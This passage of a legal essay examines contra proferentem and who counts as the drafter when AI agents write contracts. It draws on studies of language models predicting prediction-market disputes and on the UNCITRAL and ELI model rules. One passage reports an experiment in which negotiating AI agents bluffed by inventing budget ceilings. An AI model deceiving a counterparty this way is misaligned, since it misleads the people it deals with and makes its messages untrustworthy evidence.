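American courts have applied the rule most harshly to insurers, yet insurers have kept much of their unclear wording. One standard clause covers "invasion of the right of private occupancy". In 2001 a federal appeals court had to decide whether it covered a Delaware county sued for blocking a developer's plans. Insurers had used the clause for at least twenty years, and courts had disagreed about its meaning throughout. The court ruled against the insurer and said it "cannot conceive of an answer" to why insurers had never clarified the words.

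Boardman (2006) argues in *Contra Proferentem* that insurers keep ambiguous clauses because courts have already settled what they mean. An insurer loses money on the first ruling against it, because it collected premiums for a lower level of cover than it now owes. The next year it charges for the higher level. From then on it knows what the clause costs, whereas new wording would have no case law behind it.

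The industry's way of drafting adds to this. The Insurance Services Office writes standard forms for American property and casualty insurers and pools their claims data, which they need to set premiums. The data are most useful when everyone uses the same words and courts have interpreted them. Boardman's example is whether lost computer files count as damage to "tangible property". Once courts have decided, insurers can either charge for the risk or exclude it, and they may not much mind which. Even a split between courts helps insurers predict later rulings, because some judges treat the disagreement as evidence of ambiguity and rule for the policyholder.

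The policyholder who wins the first case benefits. But later policyholders can't learn the clause's legal meaning by reading it, so some will never claim money that a court would award them. Boardman calls this a private conversation between drafters and courts.

This is a serious objection to the economic argument, because insurers know about the ambiguity, can afford to fix it and still prefer to keep it, so cheaper checking would not change their minds. But the objection depends on the same words appearing in a great many contracts and on the drafter being able to reprice those contracts after a ruling, and these conditions are unusual outside insurance. In the delivery case, no court's reading of "30 days" would give the supplier anything it could not get by writing "30 working days". Boardman accepts that ordinary commercial drafters drop a term if courts keep misreading it, and that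 even insurers rewrite clauses that would make them cover a risk they consider uninsurable.

AI might help the policyholder more than the insurer here. The policyholder could use it to learn from the case law how courts interpret the clause.

### Can software find the ambiguity in time?

The €1 figure assumes that a cheap check finds the ambiguities that later cause trouble. Prediction markets are a good place to test this because they produce huge numbers of short contracts and keep public records of disputes. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, with written rules for deciding whether it has. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed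 about whether that was a suit.

In 2026 Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal reported in Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* that they could predict such disputes from the text of the rules. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, score 10,000 contracts from the platforms Polymarket and Kalshi on ten kinds of flaw, each on a scale from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous). They then trained a statistical model on the scores and the record of disputes. The best predictors included a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which entity counted, and the lack of a named source for settling the result.

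Hall and Paschal's model gave the disputed contract the higher risk score in about three-quarters of random pairs of one disputed and one undisputed contract. This is an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Contracts with the model's worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with its best.

Hall and Paschal point out that GPT-4.1's training data may have covered some of the disputes, which would inflate the result. And clearer wording might not have prevented the disputes, because events that are hard to judge are probably also hard to write rules for.

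Wen and colleagues got a much worse result. They gave four language models the rules of 1,098 events, half of them disputed, and asked which ones would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes mostly come from events outside the text, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation. The difference in method probably matters too, since Wen and colleagues gave their models only twelve examples to learn from, while Hall and Paschal trained on thousands of outcomes. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is works poorly compared with testing the text on concrete cases.

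The largest study supports Hall and Paschal on the ranking but also shows its limits. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examined 529,408 Polymarket contracts with a usable dispute record. They predicted disputes using only information available when each contract was listed, with an AUC of 0.78. The contract's topic accounts for part of that result, but the wording mattered too. In adjusted comparisons, each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. The odds were about five times as high for contracts without an identifiable source as for those that relied on an automatic data feed.

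However, traders disputed only 0.31% of these contracts, so most warnings would be false alarms. Averaged over different cut-offs, about 1.2% of the contracts the model flagged ended in a dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore recommend using the scores to sort contracts into risk groups, not to predict individual disputes. This may be good enough for a drafter, because a 1.2% risk is close to the 1% in the delivery example, where even a €50 repair was worth making.

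*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests something closer to what a contract lawyer does. The researchers used AI to insert flaws, including nearly 4,900 ambiguities, into more than 7,500 contracts and asked four models to find them. In one test, the models saw the original and the altered contract and only had to say whether there was a flaw. On commercial contracts with planted internal ambiguities, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of the flawed contracts, but about half its alarms were wrong. GPT-4o-mini was right about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

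These models were small even by 2025 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems miss. The false alarms are more informative, because almost any sentence has a second reading if one looks hard enough, and a checker can therefore catch nearly every real problem by flagging nearly everything.

I'd expect a €1 check to find "30 days" easily.

Fixing an ambiguity can take more work than finding it, because the other side has to agree to the change. Two AI agents could add "calendar" in seconds if neither user minds, but if each user wants a different reading, they have to bargain over price and speed again. Checking also can't find an ambiguity that depends on facts nobody has thought of, and as checking improves, such ambiguities will account for a larger share of the remaining disputes. The economic argument is weak in those disputes, because the threat of a loss can't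 make a drafter fix a problem it couldn't have found.

### Making the better-informed party speak

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner suggested a different purpose for rules like contra proferentem, which is to get a party to reveal information. They argued that some default rules do more good by imposing a result the parties would not have wanted, whereas most scholars then thought a default should copy what the parties would have wanted. A party can escape the unwanted result only by writing an express term, and that term informs the other side. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default and mentioned contra proferentem as an example in a footnote.

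Suppose the supplier knows that its orders take about 40 days. It has no reason to mention this if a court would accept its reading of "30 days". But if a court would read the phrase against the supplier, the supplier will write "30 working days" instead. The buyer then learns that the goods may take six weeks, and can pay for faster delivery or go elsewhere.

This works only if the rule penalises the party that has the information and that party would otherwise prefer to keep quiet. The other side must also read the new term and use it, and the benefit must outweigh the occasional windfall, such as the one in the Minnesota truck-rental case. On this theory, that windfall was useful because it gave other insurers a reason to state their limits properly.

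The economist Eric Maskin argued that parties have equally strong reasons to exchange information without a penalty default, and the legal scholar Eric Posner argued that none of Ayres and Gertner's examples is clearly a penalty default. Horton thinks the penalty default theory makes sense for the tie-breaking version of the rule but not for the strict version. Most consumers don't read standard forms, so better disclosure doesn't reach them. And because the strict version ignores outside evidence, a firm gains nothing in court from having explained a term in conversation. Explanations also slow down sales. Judge Frank Easterbrook, upholding terms that came in the box with a computer, wrote that reading them out by phone "would anesthetize rather than enlighten many potential buyers".

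These objections are weaker between firms. Somebody usually reads a negotiated contract, and under the tie-breaking version an email explaining the term counts as evidence. But the drafter may know less than the other party. If the buyer's agent proposed "within 30 days", the supplier knows more about its own production times, yet contra proferentem penalises the buyer.

### Protecting the weaker party

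Many standard forms come from a stronger party that will not negotiate. According to the argument from bargaining power, these forms contain terms that customers would have refused if they had read them and had a choice. When a term has two reasonable meanings, a court can bring the contract closer to what customers expected by choosing the meaning that favours them. Some judges and scholars add that this rule shifts money from rich firms to poorer customers.

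The rule serves either purpose poorly. As Horton notes, it applies to every ambiguous clause in a standard form, including fair ones, but not to a harsh clause that is clear. American courts can already strike out grossly unfair terms under a separate doctrine, unconscionability. Economists also dispute whether the terms are bad, since a firm with market power may do better by offering good terms and charging a high price.

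Horton objects that taxes redistribute money better than the rule does. Suppose the rule transfers $10 from every corporation to consumers but wastes another $1 by giving some contracts a meaning that neither side wanted. The government could abolish the rule, tax each corporation $11 and give consumers more at the same cost to the firms. The rule also helps only people who end up in a dispute, some of whom are wealthy, and firms can raise their prices to pay for it.

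A more modest version of the argument holds. Some ambiguity will remain however carefully a firm drafts, and somebody has to bear the resulting loss. A large firm can spread the loss over thousands of sales, while a customer may face it once and be unable to absorb it. If the firm raises its prices slightly, its customers are in effect buying insurance against unclear wording. This is a good reason for consumer rules like those in the EU and the UK, even though it doesn't make the contract fair or redistribute wealth. It gives little support for ruling against a small supplier that wrote the contract for a large buyer.

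### One promise to thousands of customers

Horton's own argument concerns forms that a firm uses many times. Ford promised an "upgraded radiator" to hundreds of thousands of buyers and fitted the same radiator in every truck. If the phrase's meaning depended on what each salesman had said, Ford could not have kept all its promises with the same radiator. A standard promise should therefore have one meaning, and the strict version of the rule ensures that it does by excluding evidence of individual conversations.

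Horton adds that firms have mixed motives. Clear forms help their own staff know what the company has promised, but vague terms give firms room to do less and can block class actions. In one dispute, in which Horton did some work for the plaintiffs, Pacific Bell had promised advertisers that it would deliver its directories to "its business and residential telephone customers". The company could later argue about whether that meant all of them. Some banks calculated interest on a 360-day year while their loan documents said only "per annum", and they defeated class actions because courts found the phrase ambiguous. Reading ambiguous terms against the firm removes the advantage it gains from them.

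One weakness is that a single meaning need not be the one that hurts the drafter. A court could choose the most reasonable reading and apply it to every customer. The Restatement already says courts should treat similar users of a standard form alike where reasonable, although Horton found that courts had cited this provision only nine times.

Horton's point about motives is the best reply. If a firm loses only when its reading is the less reasonable one, it can still gain by leaving a term vague and later arguing for the meaning that costs it less. So courts should exclude individual evidence for the sake of uniformity, but the firm should lose because that discourages deliberate vagueness.

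The insurance clauses Boardman discusses have acquired fairly uniform legal meanings, but customers still don't know what those meanings are. This uniformity is less useful to people who never go to court.

### What changes when one side or both have capable AI

If both sides have capable AI, the disclosure argument holds only in part. The buyer's agent can see that "30 days" has two meanings, so no penalty is needed to make the supplier point this out. But the agent can't see the supplier's production records, so there is still a reason to make the supplier disclose how long its orders take. That reason applies whichever agent wrote the clause, so it supports putting the loss on the better-informed party, who may not be the drafter.

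Capable AI on both sides does weaken one of Horton's objections. An agent can read every standard form and stay attentive throughout a phone call, so the disclosure no longer goes unnoticed.

The argument from bargaining power still holds wherever the form can't be negotiated. A consumer's agent may understand an unclear clause perfectly and still be unable to change it. The agent could look for a better contract elsewhere, and if enough agents did this, firms would have to compete on the terms they offer. Economists once thought that a minority of careful shoppers already had this effect. Shopping around would not work where competitors all use the same form, as many insurers do.

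Horton's uniformity argument hardly depends on AI, because it rests on one firm making the same promise to many people. It still applies to Ford's radiators even if every buyer has an excellent agent, but not to a clause that two agents wrote for a single delivery. The argument is harder to apply when a firm's agent words the promise differently for each customer but the firm performs it in the same way for all of them. Reading each version against the firm would not then guarantee that they all have the same meaning.

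If both firms in the delivery contract have capable agents, this leaves little reason to make the drafter bear the loss. The cost saving is gone, the supplier has the private information regardless of who wrote the clause, neither firm dictated the terms, and there is only one contract to interpret. A fixed rule still helps by telling the firms in advance who will lose, but a different fixed rule might do this equally well.

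The case for the rule is strongest if only the drafter has capable AI. The drafter can then spend €1 to find the second meaning, which the other side probably won't notice. The drafter could also use its system to look for phrases that sound generous but allow a narrow reading later. In that situation, disclosure, protection of the weaker party and the need to discourage deliberate vagueness all support the rule.

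If only the party that didn't draft the contract has capable AI, the rule can reward that party for not pointing out an ambiguity. Suppose a small supplier writes its own one-page contract and sends it to a large buyer. The buyer's agent notices that "30 days" is unclear but says nothing. If the goods are late and the other evidence is evenly balanced, the buyer collects €20,000 under contra proferentem. Both the cost argument and the disclosure argument favour putting the loss on the buyer. The bargaining power argument doesn't help the buyer either, and the uniformity argument matters only if the supplier uses the same contract for many customers.

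American procurement law deals with a similar problem by requiring bidders to ask about obvious ambiguities. But courts set that standard for human contractors, and an AI agent may notice far more ambiguities than they would.

Courts would also struggle to tell which of these situations applied. Two firms may have AI agents of very different quality, and their users may not know it, as Anthropic's marketplace experiment suggests. A judge reviewing the contract two years later would have even less information.

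## Who counts as the drafter when an AI system wrote the words

Contra proferentem can only apply against a party to the contract. In the delivery case, it has applied against the supplier whenever "its agent proposed the clause", a phrase that combines three questions. The first is which party the message containing "within 30 days" is attributed to. The second is whether the message binds that party. The third is whether that party is the proferens, so that an unclear phrase in the message counts against it.

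The supplier's agent sent an offer and the buyer's agent sent an acceptance. The law treats the offer as the supplier's act and the acceptance as the buyer's, so both firms are bound. But at most one of them can be the proferens for the delivery clause, and attribution alone can't show which firm that is.

No court seems to have applied contra proferentem to terms that an AI system wrote. A columnist in Precision Farming Dealer, an American trade magazine, looked for such a ruling and found none. The law on attribution is more developed.

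### Whose act the output is

In English law, an AI system can't be a party to a contract because it has no legal personality. Holder and McDonald (2026) explain in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* that its contracts belong to whoever deploys it. They base this on the law of agency, under which one person can make contracts for another, but they find that this law fits awkwardly when a system produces results that nobody intended or foresaw.

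Deborah DeMott wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. According to *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), she regards an AI agent as a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys, "and not the common law agent of either".

The disagreement over whether an AI system is an agent or a tool matters less than it seems for deciding who supplied the words. Suppose a supplier tells its system never to promise delivery in under 45 days, and the system offers a buyer delivery in 30. The words come from the supplier's side on either view. A human sales agent who made that offer would have exceeded their authority, but the supplier would usually still be bound if it had let the buyer believe the agent could set delivery dates. If the system is a tool, the supplier is bound much as if its own staff had typed the offer.

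UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, considers these systems tools. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide to enacting it. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. This one applies to any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, including systems whose output nobody can predict exactly.

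Article 5 stops a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 6 protects contracts written in computer code in a similar way. Article 7 then covers attribution:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies. They may have done so in a framework contract or by accepting the rules of a trading platform.
2. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
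3. A court can't deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law decides what follows from attribution.

Under the second rule, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. The guide lists factors a court might consider, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known what the system was doing. In the delivery case, each firm runs its own agent, so it is responsible for that agent's messages.

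According to the guide, attribution identifies the person "behind" the output but does not settle the legal consequences. The guide's remarks on contracts in code also leave "the determination and interpretation of contract terms" to other law. A court could therefore apply every article of the Model Law to the delivery contract and still not know which firm should lose if "30 days" is unclear.

Another passage in the guide puts a risk on both firms and gives no reason to choose between them. It starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in trade "bears the risk of the output of that system". The buyer might argue that this includes the risk of unclear output, but the buyer's acceptance was also the output of an automated system.

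### When a user can disown the output

A firm may accept that its agent sent a message but argue that the message should not bind it. Article 8 of the Model Law, which states can leave out when they enact the rest, allows this if the firm could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. The parties can also agree on a different rule.

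If the supplier's agent had promised a custom-built machine "within 30 hours", the supplier might well escape the promise, because any buyer in that trade would realise something had gone wrong. The supplier has a weaker case for escaping "within 30 days", because it could easily have expected its agent to write such an ordinary phrase, and the buyer had no reason to suspect a malfunction.

The supplier could reply that it expected its agent to promise 30 working days, not 30 calendar days. But the court has to decide which of the two the agent promised, and the supplier needs to be released only if the answer is calendar days. If the court reads the phrase that way only because the supplier is the proferens, releasing the supplier because that reading was unexpected would cancel the rule the court had just applied. The guide gives a court a good reason to refuse, since article 8 concerns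 the output that the system generates, and the output here was the phrase "within 30 days", which was not surprising.

The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model laws, has written rules for digital assistants, which are AI systems that shop on behalf of consumers. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the rules. Under article 22, a consumer is not responsible for an assistant's action that departs from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to let the consumer confirm or object to a contract, or else to let the consumer opt out entirely. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that the rules were unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably.

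A confirmation step helps more with unwanted purchases than with unclear terms. A consumer who sees "within 30 days" on the screen and taps "confirm" has agreed to the phrase, probably without noticing that it has two meanings.

The institute and UNCITRAL are now preparing terms that businesses could put into their own contracts. Their draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), starts from the same position as the Model Law, that whoever uses a system bears the legal effects of its actions. It then offers four ways to treat an "unexpected outcome". The table assumes that the supplier's promise counts as an unexpected outcome and that the supplier first objects on day 41, the day after the goods arrive.

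| Option | What the supplier has to do | Result in the delivery case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Not bound |
| B | Notify the buyer promptly and seek its agreement | Bound unless the buyer agrees to release it |
| C | Notify the buyer promptly | Unclear if day 41 is too late, because the option sets no consequence for late notice |
| D | Notify the buyer promptly | Bound if day 41 is too late |

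The draft doesn't define "promptly" or specify whether the time runs from when the agent acts or when the user discovers the action. The starting point matters for ambiguous terms because the ambiguity tends to come to light long after the agents have agreed.

The parties also have to choose what "unexpected outcome" means. It can be an action outside the limits set in the contract, one the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that deviates from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. The last definition is risky when combined with option A. Suppose the framework contract lets each firm choose its own delivery settings, and the supplier privately sets its agent to quote in working days. If a court later reads "30 days" as calendar days, the supplier could argue that its agent deviated from that setting and that the supplier is therefore not bound. The buyer would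 then bear the loss because of an instruction it never saw, a result close to the opposite of contra proferentem.

Even a successful objection would give the supplier an odd remedy. Its agent sent an offer, and disowning that offer would undo the sale, although the goods have already arrived and the buyer may be using them. However, the guide to the Model Law lets a party use article 8 against a single term. If the delivery term were removed, a court would probably fill the gap with a reasonable time for delivery, which could help or hurt the supplier.

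None of the terms in the European Law Institute's draft of 28 May 2026 covers a clause that both firms accept as binding but read differently. The institute has not approved this working draft, and no later version seems to be public. According to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the project runs until March 2027 and will also produce consumer terms. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data contracts* lists a webinar with the institute on model terms for 9 December 2026, so there is still time to add a term on ambiguity.

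Other current work concentrates on attribution and liability. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission* that the Commission is setting up an expert group to consider the validity, risks and liability of AI-automated contracts. Russia's economy ministry proposed rules in November for deals made by AI agents, but the government still has to decide who compensates for the damage they cause, according to Vedomosti's *Минэк предложил установить правила заключения сделок от лица ИИ-агентов* (2026). Zhai (2026) argues in *Autonomous systems* that contract law needs no special regime for the legal status of AI systems, the validity of their contracts or their unexpected outputs. That may well be right, but a clause can be ambiguous even when the contract is valid and the output was expected.

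### Two decisions about automated systems

Lawyers often cite two cases on automated systems, one from Singapore and one from Canada. Neither involved an ambiguous term written by AI.

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned trading programs that exchanged the cryptocurrencies Ether and Bitcoin at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it, but the majority held Quoine liable.

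Because a program can't know anything, the court looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge. The commentary *Algorithmic contracts* explains that the dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked whether a fundamental error would have been obvious to a reasonable person aware of the circumstances.

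*Quoine* therefore helps decide whether a party is bound, but not what ambiguous words mean, because the dispute was over a price that had only one meaning. The court's test also suits programs that follow fixed rules, whereas the people who programmed a language model work for the provider and have probably never heard of the buyer or the supplier. A court that used the test for AI agents would do better to ask what the user knew when instructing the agent and while it was running.

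*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a Canadian small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website had said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A web page linked in the same message ruled out applications after travel. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had written. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

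The decision is a good example of attribution. But the chatbot's message was wrong rather than ambiguous, and Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given false information, not because it had broken a contract. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers had none to interpret.

Rivers said that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another, and that point might matter for ambiguity. A court that took the same view of contracts would be reluctant to blame a consumer for failing to ask about an unclear term, though it might expect more from a business with a capable AI agent.

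### Who supplied the words

With so little authority, courts will have to use the older rules to decide who is the proferens. In the simplest case, the supplier's agent writes the contract and the buyer's agent accepts it without changes, which makes the supplier the proferens under most versions of the rule.

A phrase that entered the contract through the supplier's offer may have come from the buyer's request. This would happen if the buyer's agent asked for a quote "with delivery within 30 days" and the supplier's agent copied those words into its offer. People copy each other's phrases too, but language models do so very readily because the request is part of the text from which they produce the reply. A court that looks only at the final document would miss that the buyer supplied the words.

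If both agents edited the contract, the court may have a complete record of which one wrote each version. The words are then easier to trace than in most human negotiations, but knowing which agent wrote them may be less informative, because a language model asked to change one figure in a clause may return the whole clause in new wording. A change in the log therefore doesn't show that either firm wanted the new words, or that anyone gained from them.

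A court could treat whoever last changed a clause as having supplied it. That rule would be easy to apply, but it would discourage agents from correcting each other's mistakes. If the buyer's agent corrected a wrong address in the supplier's delivery clause, the buyer would take on the risk of every unclear word left in that clause.

It would be better to ask whose edit introduced the disputed words, or removed the word that had made them clear. This is similar to the California rule on who caused the uncertainty. If the record doesn't show this, as in the New Jersey divorce settlement that both spouses had drafted, there is no proferens and the outcome depends on the burden of proof.

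Firms can avoid the question of who drafted a contract by opting out of contra proferentem, but the usual wording is poorly suited to contracts made by AI agents. One model clause, collected in Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term*, bases the opt-out on a statement that both parties and their lawyers have "fully reviewed and negotiated" the agreement. That would be untrue if two agents made the contract without human review. A court would probably still respect the opt-out, since firms are free to exclude the rule for any reason, but they would be wise not to base it on a false statement.

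It shouldn't matter if both agents run on the same model. Each firm gives its own copy separate instructions, and under article 7 each firm answers for what its copy sends. A firm that copies a lease from a book of forms has supplied the lease, even though the book's publisher wrote it. For the same reason, the supplier shouldn't succeed in arguing that the words came from the model's provider and that neither firm supplied them. Accepting that argument would also remove contra proferentem from nearly every contract written with AI, including consumer forms.

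The drafter is harder to identify when a single system writes for both sides. Suppose a buyer and a supplier each enter their requirements on a trading platform, and the platform's system produces the contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner recognise this problem in their comment on attribution and suggest that each party should answer only for the kinds of actions it would otherwise take itself. The supplier would then answer for the offer to sell, and the buyer for the acceptance.

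That settles attribution but helps less with the delivery clause, because a buyer is as likely to ask for a delivery time as a seller is to offer one. If the supplier chose "30 days" from a menu, it supplied the term. If the platform's system chose the phrase on its own, neither firm supplied it, and the case resembles insurance policies whose wording American states prescribe. The platform can't be the proferens in a dispute between the two firms, because it isn't a party to their sale. But if it sells its own goods through the system, it is both a party and the supplier of the words.

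Users who paste in a model's output without reading it are in a weaker position than they may expect. Under Missouri law, ambiguous language can be read against a party that did not write it but "adopted and submitted" it, according to vLex's *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), which cites a 1985 appeal decision. A supplier that emails an unread AI draft to the buyer has both adopted and submitted it.

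The *Precision Farming Dealer* columnist suggests that courts might instead treat the person who typed the prompts as the drafter. The two tests usually give the same result, but they would differ if a landlord who dislikes computers asked the tenant to have a chatbot write a farm lease on the landlord's terms. Suppose the tenant types the prompts and sends the lease to the landlord, who presents it to the tenant for signature without reading it. The tenant would be the drafter under the columnist's test, but the landlord would be the proferens under a test based on who submitted the lease.

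Submission is the better test here. The landlord set the terms and decided to put the document forward, while the tenant was closer to a typist. Submission also leaves clearer evidence, because both sides normally keep the email or document, while only one side may have the prompts. Prompts could still matter in a close case. If the tenant had told the chatbot to keep the repair clause vague, it would be wrong to hold the ambiguity against the landlord.

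### Whether the provider or a lawyer could pay

A firm that loses as proferens may want to recover the money from the provider of its AI system. The argument that the drafter can most easily fix unclear words seems to apply even more strongly to the provider. A provider could change its system once to write "calendar days" or "working days" in every future contract. At the European Law Institute's webinar, participants discussed suppliers of digital assistants as the "best risk avoiders" in this sense. But the provider usually knows nothing about the particular deal, so it can prevent common ambiguities much more easily than those that depend on details such as one firm's production times.

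The Model Law neither creates nor removes claims against providers, so the supplier would have to rely mainly on its contract with the provider. Business terms for AI services commonly offer the output "as is" and cap liability at the fees paid over a recent period. If the supplier pays €100 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most €1,200 of its €20,000 loss. It would also have to show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult when the provider promised little about the quality of the text.

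The buyer would find it even harder to recover from the supplier's provider, because the two have no contract and courts seldom award compensation for purely financial loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. The EU's 2024 product liability directive would not help either firm. It treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data.

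Consumer rules could make providers pay more often. The institute's model rules for digital assistants cover both the purchase and the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier, and they place duties on that supplier. Tang suggested that some of the liability provisions might be too burdensome and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that parts of the rules might go too far.

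A supervising lawyer is a more likely source of compensation than an AI provider. A lawyer who approves an AI system's edit has to take the same care as with a human assistant's draft, and can't answer a client's complaint by blaming the software. American professional rules also largely prevent lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance, whereas providers routinely limit their own liability.

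The client still has to prove that the unclear wording caused its loss. Suppose a supplier's lawyer overlooked the ambiguity in "30 days" and the supplier lost €20,000 to a late fee. If the lawyer had proposed "30 working days", the buyer might have refused. The English Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). A client claimed that its solicitors' poor advice had deprived it of the chance to negotiate better protection. The client had to show that it would have tried to negotiate and that there was a real chance the other side would have agreed. The court could then award damages in proportion to that chance. If there was a 40% chance that the buyer would have accepted "30 working days", and the change would have avoided the whole fee, the supplier would recover €8,000 from its lawyer and bear the other €12,000.

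A firm that loses money on an ambiguous clause can recover it from a lawyer only if a lawyer was involved in the deal. The main appeal of AI agents is that they can make small deals without a lawyer or anyone else reading the terms, so the losing firm in those deals will usually have nobody else to recover from.

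## What a contract means when no person chose its words

A firm loses under contra proferentem or the burden of proof only when the evidence doesn't settle what the contract means. If people negotiated the contract, some of that evidence comes from them. The supplier's sales manager could testify that she always quotes in working days, and an old email might support her. But if two AI agents settled on "within 30 days", perhaps nobody at either firm considered whether those were working days or calendar days, in which case no such evidence exists. The text, trade custom and past dealings can still be used as evidence, although firms that met through their agents may have no past dealings. These default rules may therefore decide more disputes than they do now.

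If Hoffman is right that contested cases seldom contain good evidence of meaning, judges would lose little useful evidence. But some disputes that now end early, because the supplier wrote "30 calendar days" in its own emails, would go to court, and it is hard to guess how many.

### Words that bind people who meant something else

Under the objective theory of contract, a party's words and conduct bind them to what a reasonable person in the other side's position would take them to mean. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contract depended on the parties "having said the same thing", whether or not they meant the same thing. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had been drinking signed a note agreeing to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had seemed serious.

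Cohen, in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, counts four versions of the objective theory of contract. In the traditional version, the parties' outward words and conduct determine their contractual intent. In another, which Cohen calls "objective as evidentiary", words and conduct are evidence of what the parties really intended. These two versions usually give the same result because people mostly mean what they say. They can give different results when a machine chose the words, because there may be no intention behind them.

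American law also considers what the parties actually meant. Under section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, if both firms meant calendar days, the contract means calendar days, even if an outsider would read it differently. If they meant different things, the result depends on what each knew or had reason to know. The buyer's meaning prevails if the supplier knew it and the buyer did not know the supplier's. It also prevails if the supplier had reason to know the buyer's meaning and the buyer had no reason to know the supplier's.

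Under Section 20, parties who meant materially different things have no agreement if they are equally innocent or equally at fault, that is, if neither had reason to know the other's meaning or both did.

The classic example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships of that name had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller delivered from the December ship, and the buyer refused the cotton because he had meant the October one. The court ruled for the buyer and gave almost no reasons, but lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the parties' minds never met. The ruling also put the loss on the seller, who was left with the cotton and any fall in its price.

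Neither section has a rule for parties who attached no particular meaning to a word, and both firms in the delivery case may be in that position. The test of what a party had reason to know can still work, because it depends on the information that party received. Suppose the buyer's agent sent the supplier's agent a schedule showing that a production line would stop on day 31. A court could find that the supplier had reason to know the buyer needed calendar days, even if no person read the schedule.

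This assumes that information sent to an agent counts as information its user has. Gilbert + Tobin note that Quoine argued for a rule of that kind in the Singapore trading case. The court instead considered what the programmer knew. Under that test, the schedule would be irrelevant, because whoever programmed the supplier's agent never saw it.

### Whether a contract needs a mind behind it

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that contract law has never required a mind. In their view, intent serves to separate promises that courts should enforce from talk that they should not. Courts have always inferred intent from outward behaviour, as in *Lucy*, so they can also infer it from an AI agent's messages. The necessary human intent lies in the decision to use the system to make deals. American statutes on electronic transactions already recognise contracts between electronic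 agents, even if no person reviewed the terms.

Gervais and Nay also ran an experiment in which one AI agent bought a software licence from another. The agents had goals but no template, and all 100 negotiations ended in agreement. The agents wrote terms that nobody had specified, and they bluffed, for example by inventing budget ceilings. Gervais and Nay conclude that a firm that delegates this much discretion should bear the risk of how its agent uses it.

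The experiment did not test whether the two sides would interpret the finished terms the same way. The bluffing also makes the messages between agents weaker evidence of what the terms mean. If the supplier's agent writes that its factory "cannot deliver before day 40", a court can't assume that this was true or that the supplier believed it.

In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman objects that whether a firm is bound is a different question from what it is bound to. The objective theory answers the first question well, but it can leave a court with two answers to the second that a reasonable person could defend.

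The legal scholar James Toomey starts from the opposite premise in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts* (2026), imagining language models that behave just like people but have no mental states. Suppose one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. A strict objective theory would treat this as a contract between the models themselves. Toomey thinks this result is absurd, so the strict theory must be wrong.

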